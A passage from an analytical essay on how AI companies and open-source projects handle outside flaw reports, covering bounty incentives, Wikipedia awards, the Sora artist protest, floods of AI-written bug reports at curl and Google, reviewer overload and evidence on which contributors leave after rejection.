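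The higher rewards may not have caused the increase in the total. Reports vary a lot from month to month and may already have been rising. When Wang and colleagues compared the trend up to July with the trend afterwards, they estimated a jump of ten flaws a month, but the margin of error ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. The total did not rise when they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got a separate, newly publicised bounty in October.

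The evidence for an improvement in quality is better. The increase in reported flaws in the most sensitive systems was large enough to stand out from the earlier trend, and nothing similar happened in two other Google bounties whose posted rewards stayed the same. The numbers are small, though, with about six such flaws in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months. Reported flaws in the second-lowest category also fell from about ten a month to about seven, which suggests that hunters shifted some of their effort to better-paid targets. An AI company that pays only for jailbreaks could draw its most capable reporters away from reporting wrong doses and mistranslations.

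Wang and colleagues also found that the number of people reporting for the first time stayed about the same each month, but a small group of unusually productive newcomers appeared. None of the most productive newcomers had come from Google's other bounties. Some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies. People who had reported to Google before found a larger share of the most valuable flaws than in earlier periods.

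The researchers explain this pattern by distinguishing professionals, who search for flaws as a major source of income, from "incidental" researchers, who notice one while using a product for something else. Professionals respond to higher rewards. Incidental researchers need enough to make writing the report worthwhile, but a larger sum makes little difference because they can't choose to come across more flaws. The data don't record anyone's motives, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding. Nearly all of an AI company's users are incidental researchers, so if the explanation is right, higher bounties would attract more skilled jailbreakers but hardly any more reports from ordinary users.

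### An award with no money attached

Recognition may do more for people who aren't looking for income. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) tested this on the German Wikipedia, where new editors could receive an "Edelweiss with Star". Winners got a small picture and a message on their talk pages, and their usernames appeared on an official list. The award carried no money, and it could hardly help anyone's career because most editors use pseudonyms.

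Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, a program listed newcomers who had edited at least twice, with five or more days between their first and last edits. Gallus then removed vandals, advertisers and people whose work had not been kept from the list. About 370 newcomers remained each month, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received the award. Nobody told the newcomers about the random choice or the experiment.

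| Share who edited again | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
| In the next month | 42% | 35% |
| In the next month, counting only edits to articles | 36% | 32% |
| In the first quarter | 52% | 47% |
| In the fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| In the fifth quarter (difference could be chance) | 21% | 20% |

The experiment included 4,007 people, and winners were chosen at random, so the gain can't be explained by their being keener to begin with. Some of the seven-point gain in the first month came from winners writing thank-you notes or tidying their own pages, but five points remained when Gallus excluded that activity. The later figures are harder to attribute to the first award alone, because some winners received a second or third one for good work. Still, this evidence on retention is much stronger than any available on the tone of rejections.

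Gallus warns against relying too much on one surprising result. By her calculation, someone who had given such awards a 5% chance of working should now put the chance at about 51%, and someone who had started at 20% should put it at 83%. An earlier experiment suggested that rewards could backfire with editors who were not yet established. The award also went only to people whose work had survived, so the result doesn't show how to keep somebody whose report the company has rejected, though a similar award could suit someone whose good report duplicated an earlier one.

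A company would have trouble copying the award exactly. Winners learned from the message that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, and experienced Wikipedians had endorsed the scheme by name. One winner wrote that contributions, "even if they may be small, are recognized here". Gallus notes that awards lose their value when they become common, so an automatic badge for every report would probably mean less.

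### Whether payment displaces other motives

Adding money to recognition won't necessarily make it work better. Gallus cites earlier research in which small cash rewards often produced worse results than none. One explanation is that an unpaid helper can see the work as a gift, but a $5 payment turns it into a badly paid job. Money may also change what an award means to the recipient.

Other evidence suggests that payment and volunteer motives can coexist. Bug hunters rank learning and enjoyment just below money, and eight of the 24 whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said something else mattered more to them than money. One reported flaws whether or not anyone paid, because they wanted to "make companies secure". The panel at the OLMo event thought early payments of $50 had helped keep the frustrated security engineer going. Tripling the top reward at Google didn't reduce the number of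 newcomers.

None of this tests what happens when a company starts paying people who used to report for nothing, which is the case that matters most. Google's reporters already knew that they might earn money, and a survey of bug hunters would miss anyone put off by payment. Raising a reward from $31,337 to $101,010 is also different from offering $10 where there was no reward before. Wang and colleagues cite a study of online crowdworkers in which higher bonuses helped if the workers believed that extra effort would improve the result. Someone who sees one bad answer by chance can put more effort into describing it, but not into finding it.

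Whether a reward is promised in advance could matter too. A bounty is, which encourages people to work for it, while the Edelweiss came as a surprise. A company could promise bounties to professionals and occasionally surprise an ordinary user with credit or a small payment, though regular reporters would soon learn to expect these rewards.

An experiment could settle much of this. A company could take users who had sent a valid report without expecting a reward, and randomly assign a third to receive a plain thank-you, a third public credit and a third $50. If 30% normally report again within six months, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain as large as the one Gallus found.

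### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024 a group of artists who had been testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it. In an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were supplying "unpaid labor through bug testing, feedback and experimental work" to a company worth $150 billion. They wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but that they had come to believe their real job was to make Sora look like a useful tool for artists. OpenAI had to approve everything they made before they could share it, and only a few, chosen by competition, would have their films screened. Three hours after the leak, OpenAI suspended access for all the artists in the programme, including those who had no part in the protest.

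OpenAI told Goldman (*OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, 2024) that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". It said that hundreds of artists had helped set priorities for new features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them with free access, grants and events. It also said that the artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private (The Decoder, *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024).

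OpenAI's defence is reasonable up to a point. Nobody forced the artists to test Sora, and they received free and unlimited use of a tool that other people badly wanted. Some 300 people had access, and the letter was signed by about 20 named people and an unknown number of anonymous testers. The others may have been content. But volunteers can still feel misled about what they agreed to. The protesters objected less to working unpaid than to doing so for what they now saw as an advertising campaign.

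The letter calls for fair compensation. A payment of $250 each, the minimum reward in OpenAI's safety bounty, would have cost about $75,000 for all 300, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But it might have made matters worse. The artists dismissed the screenings as "minimal compensation" beside the publicity that OpenAI was getting, and they could have said the same of $250. Money also wouldn't have resolved their complaint about needing approval to share their own work.

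Wikipedia's volunteers are also unpaid, but they contribute to a free encyclopedia run by a non-profit foundation. Someone who reports a flaw to an AI company may likewise be thinking of other users, such as the next parent to ask about a dose. A demand for secrecy or an invitation to appear in a promotional film could shift their attention from those users to the company's profits. A company can lower this risk by telling testers at the start what they will receive, what they may publish, and whether it plans to use their work in its marketing. Anyone who dislikes the terms can then refuse before doing any work.

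## Machine-written reports and overloaded reviewers

The work of finding and describing a software flaw used to limit how many people reported one. Now anyone can ask an AI system to search a project's code and write up whatever looks suspicious, often within minutes. This helps volunteers who have little time. But someone still has to check whether each claim is true, and checking has not become nearly as easy. When reports arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a true one may wait for months behind hundreds of false ones.

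### What a flood does to a queue

In a hypothetical example, a programme's reviewers spend an hour on each report and can check 250 a month, in the order they arrive. The programme receives 200 reports a month, of which 50 are valid. Then the monthly total rises to 2,000, while the number of valid reports stays at 50.

| | 200 reports a month | 2,000 reports a month |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checking time spent on valid reports | 25% | 2.5% |
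| Valid reports checked each month | 50 | about 6 |
| Wait for a report sent after one month | less than a day | 7 months |
| Wait for a report sent after six months | less than a day | 3.5 years |

For a simple queue with irregular arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 200 reports a month this is 1/(250 − 200), a fiftieth of a month, or about 15 hours. The formula no longer applies once arrivals exceed capacity, because the queue keeps growing. At 2,000 reports a month the backlog grows by 1,750 a month, and every 250 reports in it add a month to the wait. The reviewers now work at full capacity but get through only an eighth as many valid reports as before.

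To keep up, the programme would need at least eight times the staff. Alternatively, it could skim every report first. At five minutes each, 2,000 reports take 167 hours, which leaves 83 hours to spend an hour on each of the 83 most promising. This works as long as reviewers can recognise bad reports in a quick skim. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has some thirty billion installations. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he describes reports getting longer and more complicated as their quality fell. His team was spending "more time than ever to get less out of it than ever".

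### Google's suspension

Google runs a bounty programme, the OSS VRP, for the open-source software it releases, such as the Go programming language. On 1 October 2026 the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software itself. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's reason, a "significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of the automated submissions were valid.

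Reports sent before October are unaffected. Google may still accept some flaws through its separate bounty for cloud products, and it still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. It also still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how software is built and distributed, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Google says it will keep reworking the suspended part and will "commit to giving an update in Q1 2027". Until then, a newcomer who finds a flaw in Go but can't write a patch may have no way to earn a reward from Google for reporting it.

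Google had tried a milder defence first. Keverenge recounts that in March it complained of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some reports described imaginary ways to trigger a flaw. Others found real coding mistakes that hardly mattered, such as those in code that never runs. Google dropped the rewards for some lesser flaws and began to require better proof for some reports. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) gives the example of reproducing the flaw with OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service. Google suspended the reports about six months later, so the stricter rules had evidently not been enough.

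Google still seeks some outside reports. By March, its Chrome browser had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Google kept the Chrome bounty open and steered people towards flaws its own AI tools miss.

A shortage of people to fix flaws can close a programme too. On 27 March HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was expanding discovery, and mentioned the balance between new findings and the capacity to fix them. Eighty per cent of the fund's rewards had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had drawn on the fund since 2016 and then had to pause its own bounty, as its *Security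 Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

The reviewers at curl have received both bad and good reports in bulk. The project ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a fall in the share of valid reports over that time, from roughly one in six to one in 20 or 30. LWN lists the gentler measures Stenberg had tried before ending the bounty. He asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to hunt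 for flaws and even to invent them. People could still report flaws, but without payment.

Within weeks the bad reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, from April, Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Nearly every report showed signs of AI use, but most were now very good. Reports were also arriving about twice as often as in 2025, or one every 20 hours, according to *Daniel's week, April 18, 2026*.

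People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so ending the payments can't be the whole explanation. etn.se's *New problem* reports that the maintainers of Vim and Node.js saw it too. Better AI tools probably account for much of the change. But the payments may also matter, because Google was still paying in September and found that most automated reports were invalid.

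Better reports don't shorten the queue. If 500 of the 2,000 monthly reports in the example were valid, the wait after the first month would still be seven months. It would probably grow faster, because a valid report takes more work than a false one. Someone at curl has to write a patch, find out when the fault first appeared and publish an advisory. Many true reports are also minor. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that an AI scanner produced 45 findings about curl, of which the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Only one finding was outright wrong, but people still had to decide how much each one mattered.

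### Why reviewers need protection

Reviewers are often volunteers too, and they can also leave. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he told RedMonk that the rest of the team does not. He writes in *The pressure* that he normally works 50 hours a week and was now working more than ever. He also says that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. Node.js relies on volunteers for triage and warns that replies may be slower when those volunteers are on holiday.

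In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers all felt relief within days. They returned to neglected code and the queue of proposed changes, and remembered why they enjoyed the work. He recalled no complaints about the break. His account shows that capable, committed people found the load hard to bear even when the reports were good. It covers only one project, from one man's perspective, and doesn't establish how many reviewers have quit because of machine-written reports.

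Losing a reviewer can harm every reporter, whereas losing a reporter means losing only that person's reports. If five people share the 250 hours of checking in the example and one leaves, capacity drops to 200 hours, exactly enough for the original 200 reports. With no slack, the queue starts to grow even without a flood. A project can also recruit reporters much faster than it can train reviewers it trusts with unpublished flaws.

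Even a crude gate can therefore increase the number of valid reports that reviewers reach. Suppose it turns away 95% of the invalid reports and half of the valid ones, so that about 98 invalid and 25 valid reports get through each month. The reviewers can check them all, usually within a day, and they deal with 25 valid reports instead of six. They also have about 127 hours left for explaining rejections and helping newcomers. Most of the valid reports turned away would otherwise have sat unread for years, so an open channel would have done little for the people who sent them.

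That argument is strong as long as one valid report can replace another. But if a flaw affects only a small group of users, the excluded half may include everyone who could have reported it. The risk is serious if the gate favours people the programme already knows. According to *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported anything to it before.

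### What each defence does to a first-time reporter

Closing the channel stops every report, good or bad. While curl's form was shut, from 1 July to 3 August, only customers with paid support contracts could get security problems handled, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. Stenberg ignored one report that reached his private email address. At April's rate, about 40 reports would have arrived during the closure, perhaps six of them about real vulnerabilities. *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) says that curl received seven reports in the first week after reopening, about as many as in a normal week in April, although Stenberg had feared an avalanche. A week later, the rate was still rather low.

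Stenberg was pleased, but a company that wants to keep its reporters might worry about where the missing 40 went. Some people may have given up or looked for flaws elsewhere. The summer may also have been quiet, although Stenberg saw little slowdown on his other security teams. Other people may have reported later, since by October curl had 22 vulnerabilities awaiting its next release. One of them was only the third that the project had rated "high" since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Curl brought the release forward because of the report about it. If the same person had sent it on 1 July, nobody would have looked at it for almost five weeks.

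An invitation-only programme keeps out strangers, which makes sense when the task is to find jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic choose participants for their programmes partly by experience. The parent who reported the wrong dose in Welsh has no red-teaming experience, so would not get in, and the company probably wouldn't think to invite Welsh-speaking parents.

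Reputation scores leave a door open for proven outsiders. Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its team could handle. As Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes, it began to require a minimum "Signal", the score HackerOne gives people for the quality of their past reports. At first people without a score could still send a limited number. On 19 February the project withdrew that exception and told newcomers to contact its security stewards through the chat service Slack. A first-time reporter with a true report can still get through, but has to join the chat and approach strangers about a secret flaw. If every programme had such a rule and no side door, nobody could earn a first score. The rule has also outlasted the worst of the bad reports, since Node.js' *Security Reporting* still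 lists it. (Reputation may affect decisions even where it doesn't control entry, as the HackerOne records suggest.)

Rate limits burden newcomers much less. Someone with one flaw to report would not notice a limit of two reports a month. But a limit stops only people who send many reports from one account, so it would do little for a project that gets most of its reports from newcomers. People can also evade it by opening more accounts.

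A refundable deposit would discourage people who send reports in bulk in the hope of a reward. Suppose a sender has a 2.5% chance of winning $250, the minimum in OpenAI's safety bounty, and loses the deposit D if the report is invalid. Ignoring the cost of writing the report, sending it is worthwhile only if

0.025 × 250 > 0.975 × D

which means that D must be below about $6.41. A deposit of $7 would therefore be enough. A careful hunter whose reports are right half the time would still expect to make about $120 on each. The parent, however, has no reward to hope for and would be risking $7 to do the company a favour. Paying by card would also end anonymity. A company could charge deposits only for reports that claim a reward, and take the others free.

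Requiring proof stops claims that nobody can back up. *Do excellent vulnerability reports* asks for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, because without one the reviewers have to write it themselves. Google now wants short reports with a reproducer and "concrete proof that a bug exists", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. This is reasonable for software, and AI has made it easier. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* that a reproducer used to be complicated work and now takes "a prompt or two". The requirement adds little work for people who use AI tools, but a newcomer without them may have to give up. It also limits the number of reports less than it once did. The parent could send the conversation with the wrong dose, but a rule written for programmers might not count that as proof.

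Machines can screen reports with little effort, just as they can write them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5, given similar past cases, matched human reviewers' decisions on one type of HackerOne report 89% of the time. If a filter were right that often about both valid and invalid reports, it would pass about 45 of the 50 valid ones in the example and 215 of the 1,950 invalid ones. The reviewers could check nearly all of these 260, but the filter would wrongly reject five or six valid reports a month.

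A filter that learns from past cases would probably reject valid reports more often when they resemble none of those cases, and a rare failure may produce such a report. Checking a random sample of the rejects would reveal little, because only about one in 300 would be valid. A company could learn more by testing the filter on old reports that turned out to be true, especially the unusual ones. AI can also reduce the work that follows a report. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes a system that looks for the cause of a flaw and writes a patch. According to the same announcement, AI scanners often raise false alarms and leave developers to sort them out.

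### Newcomers suspected of using AI

Code reviewers outside security face a similar flood of AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were seen as a problem by 61%, and as a major one by 26%. One reviewer objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

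The researchers asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed all automatic tests. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's work and 20% an AI's. For documentation, the figures were 85% and 67%. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits because the question about AI always came second and put more stress on the need for an explanation.

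Reviewers were less severe towards individual newcomers than these figures might suggest. Asked how they handled newcomers who seemed to have sent AI work without much thought, they could choose several answers:

| Response | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Ask the newcomer to show understanding before review | 56% |
| Ask for a discussion of the problem first | 38% |
| Apply a stricter standard than for regular contributors | 33% |
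| Screen the work automatically first | 30% |
| Move it down the queue | 24% |
| Close work that looks like unedited AI output | 13% |
| No special treatment | 17% |

A professional response to first comments mattered a lot to 82% of reviewers, and good evidence of testing to 81%, but an active GitHub profile mattered as much to only 23%. These reviewers would therefore judge a newcomer mostly on the current exchange, which is much fairer than using a reputation score. A reporting channel could judge reporters the same way by asking one specific question and closing the report only if no sensible answer comes. Asking takes staff time, though, and an AI agent may answer well enough to keep its report open.

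Reviewers may treat contributors more harshly than they say they do. Rahman and colleagues note that respondents may have given answers that made them look good, and cite research that found aggressive closing was the most common countermeasure in projects' written policies. They also cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that maintainers accepted work from one-time contributors 18% less often than the earlier trend predicted. Worse contributions could explain some of the difference.

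Suspicion also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Reviewers have to guess from its style who wrote a text. 65% said a vague description that looked machine-written made them more likely to put off a review. Someone who found a flaw themselves but used AI to describe it in a second language could easily give that impression. Some reviewers said they had become blunter and taught less. One had "stopped writing long educational comments" on apparently unedited AI work, but still helped newcomers who first showed that they understood the work.

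### Twenty million blocks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have been making this kind of trade for much longer. In The Conversation's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*, Ryan McGrady, a researcher and Wikipedia volunteer, analyses two decades of blocks on the English edition. Only administrators, whom the community elects, can block someone from editing. The number of administrators fell from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800, while the encyclopedia kept growing and passed seven million articles in May 2025.

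Administrators now use bots to block proxies, services that hide where a user is connecting from, before anyone has misused them. One such bot has made more blocks than any other account on the site. These blocks probably prevent much abuse, but McGrady points out that they sometimes stop well-meaning people. Someone who uses a proxy for privacy could be blocked before making a first edit.

McGrady then excluded proxy blocks to look at how administrators treated people. These blocks have become longer on average, and more of them give a general reason such as "disruption". Administrators can pick that word from a ready-made list, which saves time, but a newcomer may not know what it means. McGrady cites research in which people who found a sanction vague or unfair were more likely to leave or persist than to reform. Semi-automated reverting had earlier saved editors time in a similar way,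 but it also reduced conversation.

McGrady reads these changes as signs that the volunteers increasingly put prevention, efficiency and quality ahead of rehabilitating new users. The logs are consistent with this, but we can't tell from them how many of the blocked people would have become good editors. Some of the change may also be a response to worse behaviour, since blocks for advertising and for running several deceptive accounts have increased. The number of contributors has held fairly steady at about 40,000 since 2010, but stricter blocking may still have kept out people who could have shared the administrators' work.

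## Whether the evidence carries over to AI companies

AI companies turn some reporters away for the same reason as Wikipedia's administrators and curl's maintainers, which is that reviewers' time is short. The case for thinking this dangerous has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious flaws reach an AI company only through outside reporters.
2. Rejection, hostility and silence make contributors leave.
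3. The losses fall most heavily on people unlike the existing core of contributors.
4. AI reporting channels resemble peer production in the ways that matter here.
5. So a company that handles its reporters badly will miss rare failures.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company could lose many reporters and still hear about every flaw if similar people soon replaced them. The size of the losses also matters, because a company that loses one reporter in a hundred will hear almost as much as before.

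### Flaws that only outsiders report, and rejections that drive them off

Users have found flaws that companies missed. In 2021, after dropping its cropping tool, Twitter published the code and held a competition at DEF CON to find biases in it. Li and colleagues report that Twitter's researchers then acknowledged that a professional audit can't foresee every problem. It is safer to say that companies would learn of some flaws much later without users than to say they would never find them. Google might eventually have noticed the mistranslated condolences by itself, and replaying past conversations will catch more errors of that kind. The delay is enough for the argument, because a wrong dose can hurt a child in any week before the company corrects it.

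Most of the evidence that people leave after bad treatment can't rule out that they were less committed from the start. Asking people why they left partly avoids this problem. Rahman and colleagues' survey of code reviewers cites a study by Steinmacher and others of people whose pull requests had failed. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. People can misjudge their own motives, and the most disheartened may not have responded to Steinmacher's survey. Still, the result suggests that rejection discourages some people and that many others can tolerate it.

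### Why women leave Wikipedia sooner

If a company loses reporters of all kinds at the same rate, it receives slightly fewer reports of every kind of failure. The argument depends on the company losing more of the people who notice failures the core group misses. Newcomers are more likely than experienced editors to leave after their edits are reverted, but they may otherwise be just like the core group. Gender offers the best test because researchers have studied it far more than most other differences.

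Lam, Uduwage and colleagues (2011), in *WP:Clubhouse?*, examined 113,848 editors of the English Wikipedia who had disclosed their gender. Women made up 16% of those who started in 2009, but they made only 9% of that group's edits. Among editors with more than about 500 edits, the share of women was around 6%. Women stopped editing sooner than men, and other editors reverted their early work more often. These figures leave out reverts that repaired vandalism:

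| Edit | Women's edits reverted | Men's edits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Second and third | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Fourth to seventh | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Eighth to fifteenth | 3.5% | 3.1% |

From the eighth edit onwards, the differences were small enough to be chance.

Lam and colleagues found no sign that a revert discouraged women more than men. They used a Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate at which people leave. Having all of one's first-day edits reverted, for reasons other than vandalism, multiplied that rate by 1.39. The extra factor for women was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.20.

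Lam and colleagues' figures imply that the extra reverts women receive explain very little of the gender gap, although they conclude that the gap comes more from those reverts than from women reacting more strongly to them. Other editors reverted women's first edits about two percentage points more often than men's. An increase of 0.02 in the share of reverted edits multiplies the rate of leaving by 1.39^0.02, or about 1.007. After the regression allowed for reverts, women still left at 1.28 times the rate of men, so nearly all of the difference must have another cause.

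The finding that women and men react alike also has a weakness. Only 2.8% of all editors had disclosed their gender, compared with 35% of those with at least 1,000 edits. A woman who quit after her first revert had probably not disclosed hers, so the sample includes few of the people who matter most for this question.

Other women may never have started editing. Lam and colleagues' most trusted estimate is that women were about 47% of Wikipedia's readers, so the steepest drop in their share came between reading and editing, before anyone could revert their work. Part of the reason may be that they expected a bad reception. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, once asked nearly 80,000 users what they would most like to change. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that women associated the site with words such as "condescending"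 and "rude", while men associated it with words such as "complex" and "algorithm".

The shortage of women also seems to have affected Wikipedia's content. Lam and colleagues found that it covered subjects of particular interest to women less well than those of particular interest to men. This is fairly similar to a company missing flaws that only one group would notice, although the gap in coverage may be due as much to women not joining as to women leaving.

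### Gender and ethnicity in code review

The evidence from GitHub is more mixed. *Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell et al., 2017) examined about three million pull requests and found that projects accepted 78.7% of women's and 74.6% of men's. But among outsiders to a project whose profiles revealed their gender, projects accepted women's pull requests 1.2 percentage points less often than men's, after the researchers matched the requests on other characteristics. Among outsiders with gender-neutral profiles, women and men did about equally well. The penalty is small compared with the 2.9 points by which men's acceptance rate rose between their 16th and 32nd pull requests in the same data.

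*Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (Sultana, Turzo and Bosu, 2022) repeated the comparison on 1,010 projects, divided into 14 sets, with more controls for the contributor and the change. Acceptance differed by gender in 13 of the sets, but seven favoured men and six favoured women. In all four sets drawn from GitHub, women with gender-neutral profiles did worse than other women, the opposite of what Terrell and colleagues found. The clearest gap was in reviewing, where women reviewed significantly less code than men in 11 of the 14 sets. Projects mostly choose reviewers by invitation. *Women's Participation in Open Source Software* (Trinkenreich, 2021) covers 51 articles and reports that women wrote fewer than 5% of pull requests, with acceptance rates similar to or higher than men's.

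Acceptance also differs slightly by perceived ethnicity. In *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity*, Nadri, Rodríguez-Pérez and Nagappan (2021) used software to guess ethnicity from names in more than two million pull requests. Contributors whose names were classed as White had 6% to 10% higher odds of acceptance than others. If projects accept 80% of the others' work, the difference is about 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Asian, Hispanic and Black contributors did better when the person deciding seemed to belong to the same group, though the data included few Black reviewers. Rahman and colleagues' paper on stalled pull requests also cites a finding that developers from less developed countries submit fewer pull requests and face more rejection. Differences in experience might explain some of this.

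*Going Farther Together*, by Qiu, Nolte and colleagues, followed 58,091 GitHub contributors, about half of them women, and counted people as gone after a year without activity. Women left earlier than men overall. In teams whose members had more varied programming backgrounds, though, women were less likely than men to leave early. The study can't show that the mix of backgrounds caused this, but it suggests that a higher rate of leaving isn't a fixed trait of women.

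So women do leave sooner, but there is little sign that the same rejection hurts them more than men, and the extra rejections they get are few and vary from project to project. This is fairly good news for a company, because it can control how it treats people but not how sensitive they are. The evidence is much less clear for the people this argument is mainly about, because none of these studies compared contributors by native language, disability or occupation. Those are more likely than gender to determine who notices a wrong dose given in Welsh.

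### How a small group can shrink unnoticed

Suppose that N people report for the first time each month, and that a share r of each month's active reporters return the next month. The active group then consists of this month's N newcomers, Nr from last month, Nr² from the month before, and so on. The sum settles at

active reporters = new reporters per month ÷ (1 − monthly return rate)

In an invented example, a majority group gains 950 reporters a month and a minority group gains 50.

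| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reporters per month | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Active if both groups return at 0.8 | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Active if the minority's rate falls to 0.5 | 4,750 | 100 | 4,850 |

The minority loses 60% of its active reporters, while the total falls by only 3%. Most of the loss happens quickly. The minority has 175 active reporters left after one month and about 109 after four. A manager who watches only the total might attribute the drop to a quiet season.

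The effect on the reports the company receives is much larger than 3%. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 conversations that members of the minority have, and in nobody else's. Each reporter has 100 conversations a month and reports a tenth of the flaws they meet. The company would receive a report about every four months with 250 active reporters, and about every ten months with 100. Its chance of hearing about the flaw within six months would fall from 78% to 45%, by the formula for the chance of at least one report.

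Real projects can show a similar pattern. *Modeling Gender Differences in Membership Change in Open Source Software Projects* (Newton and Song, 2022) looked closely at 15 projects with both men and women. Contributors overall were more likely to stay than to leave after contributing, but women were more likely to leave. In a larger sample, projects with at least one woman had lower turnover than similar projects without any, so low turnover on a team doesn't prove that everyone is staying.

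Ordinary rejection probably wouldn't cause a fall as large as the one from 0.8 to 0.5, though. Suppose that everyone sends one report a month, 80% return after an acceptance, and a rejection halves the odds of returning, as reverts seem to do on Wikipedia. Then 67% return after a rejection. Even if the company rejected every report from the minority, 150 of them would still be active.

Smaller differences in treatment would have smaller effects. If the company rejected 7% of the minority's reports and 5% of the majority's, roughly the gap for first edits on Wikipedia, the minority would have only about 1% fewer active volunteers than under equal treatment. If it rejected 60% of the minority's reports and 20% of the majority's, the minority would have about a fifth fewer. A company might unintentionally create a gap that wide if its reviewers can't read the minority's language, or if its scope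 excludes the kind of flaw the minority usually encounters.

Recruitment matters as much as retention in this model. If 20 members of the minority joined each month instead of 50, perhaps because the form was available only in English, the group would also shrink to 100, even if the company's treatment of volunteers didn't change.

### Private reports to a private company

Wikipedia's editors are building something that anyone may use, whereas a reporter is helping a business. Because the product was never partly theirs, reporters may care less about a rejection, but they also have less reason to put up with one. The parent who reported the Welsh dosage error has a motive that many Wikipedians lack, because they want correct answers in future. That may lead them to report again or to switch to a competitor.

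The problem seems to persist when outsiders do work for companies. The bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed report mainly to companies and organisations, and they rated slow or missing replies as their biggest challenge. Volunteers also tend to fare worse than employees in projects that include both. Rahman and colleagues' paper on stalled pull requests cites a study in which outside contributors were rejected more often and waited longer than employees.

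React, a tool for building web pages, is one such project. Facebook, now Meta, created it, and outsiders contribute alongside the company's staff. *Interact and React* (2025) reports that the project accepted 24.6% of men's pull requests, 20.4% of women's and 4.0% of those from people whose gender the researcher couldn't infer. These figures combine staff with volunteers, so they may partly reflect who works at Meta. The project's list of known problems is closer to a reporting channel. Raising new problems made up 65% of women's activity there and 49% of men's, while men spent a larger share of their activity resolving problems. If women left a project like this, it would therefore lose more reports than their share of the code suggests.

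A private rejection may embarrass the reporter less than a public revert because nobody else sees it. But this also means that no bystander can object to a bad decision, whereas any Wikipedian can restore an edit that someone reverted wrongly. If a visible name affects the verdict, as some of the GitHub results suggest, the company can treat people more fairly by hiding names from its reviewers, which would be much harder on a public site.

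People whose reports a company ignores can also go public, which weakens the claim that the company will never hear of the flaw. Li and colleagues mention YouTube creators who believed that the site's algorithm was penalising LGBTQ content and turned to Twitter after the developer didn't respond. But going public works best for people with a following or a striking story. The parent might get a few sympathetic replies, and the company might never see them.

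### People who report once

Many reporters never meant to come back, so nothing the company does will retain them, and this weakens the argument considerably. In Li and colleagues' four Twitter audits, only 6% to 14% of participants posted more than once. If the return rate is zero, the model's active group is just each month's newcomers, and reporters who leave after a rejection would not have reported again anyway.

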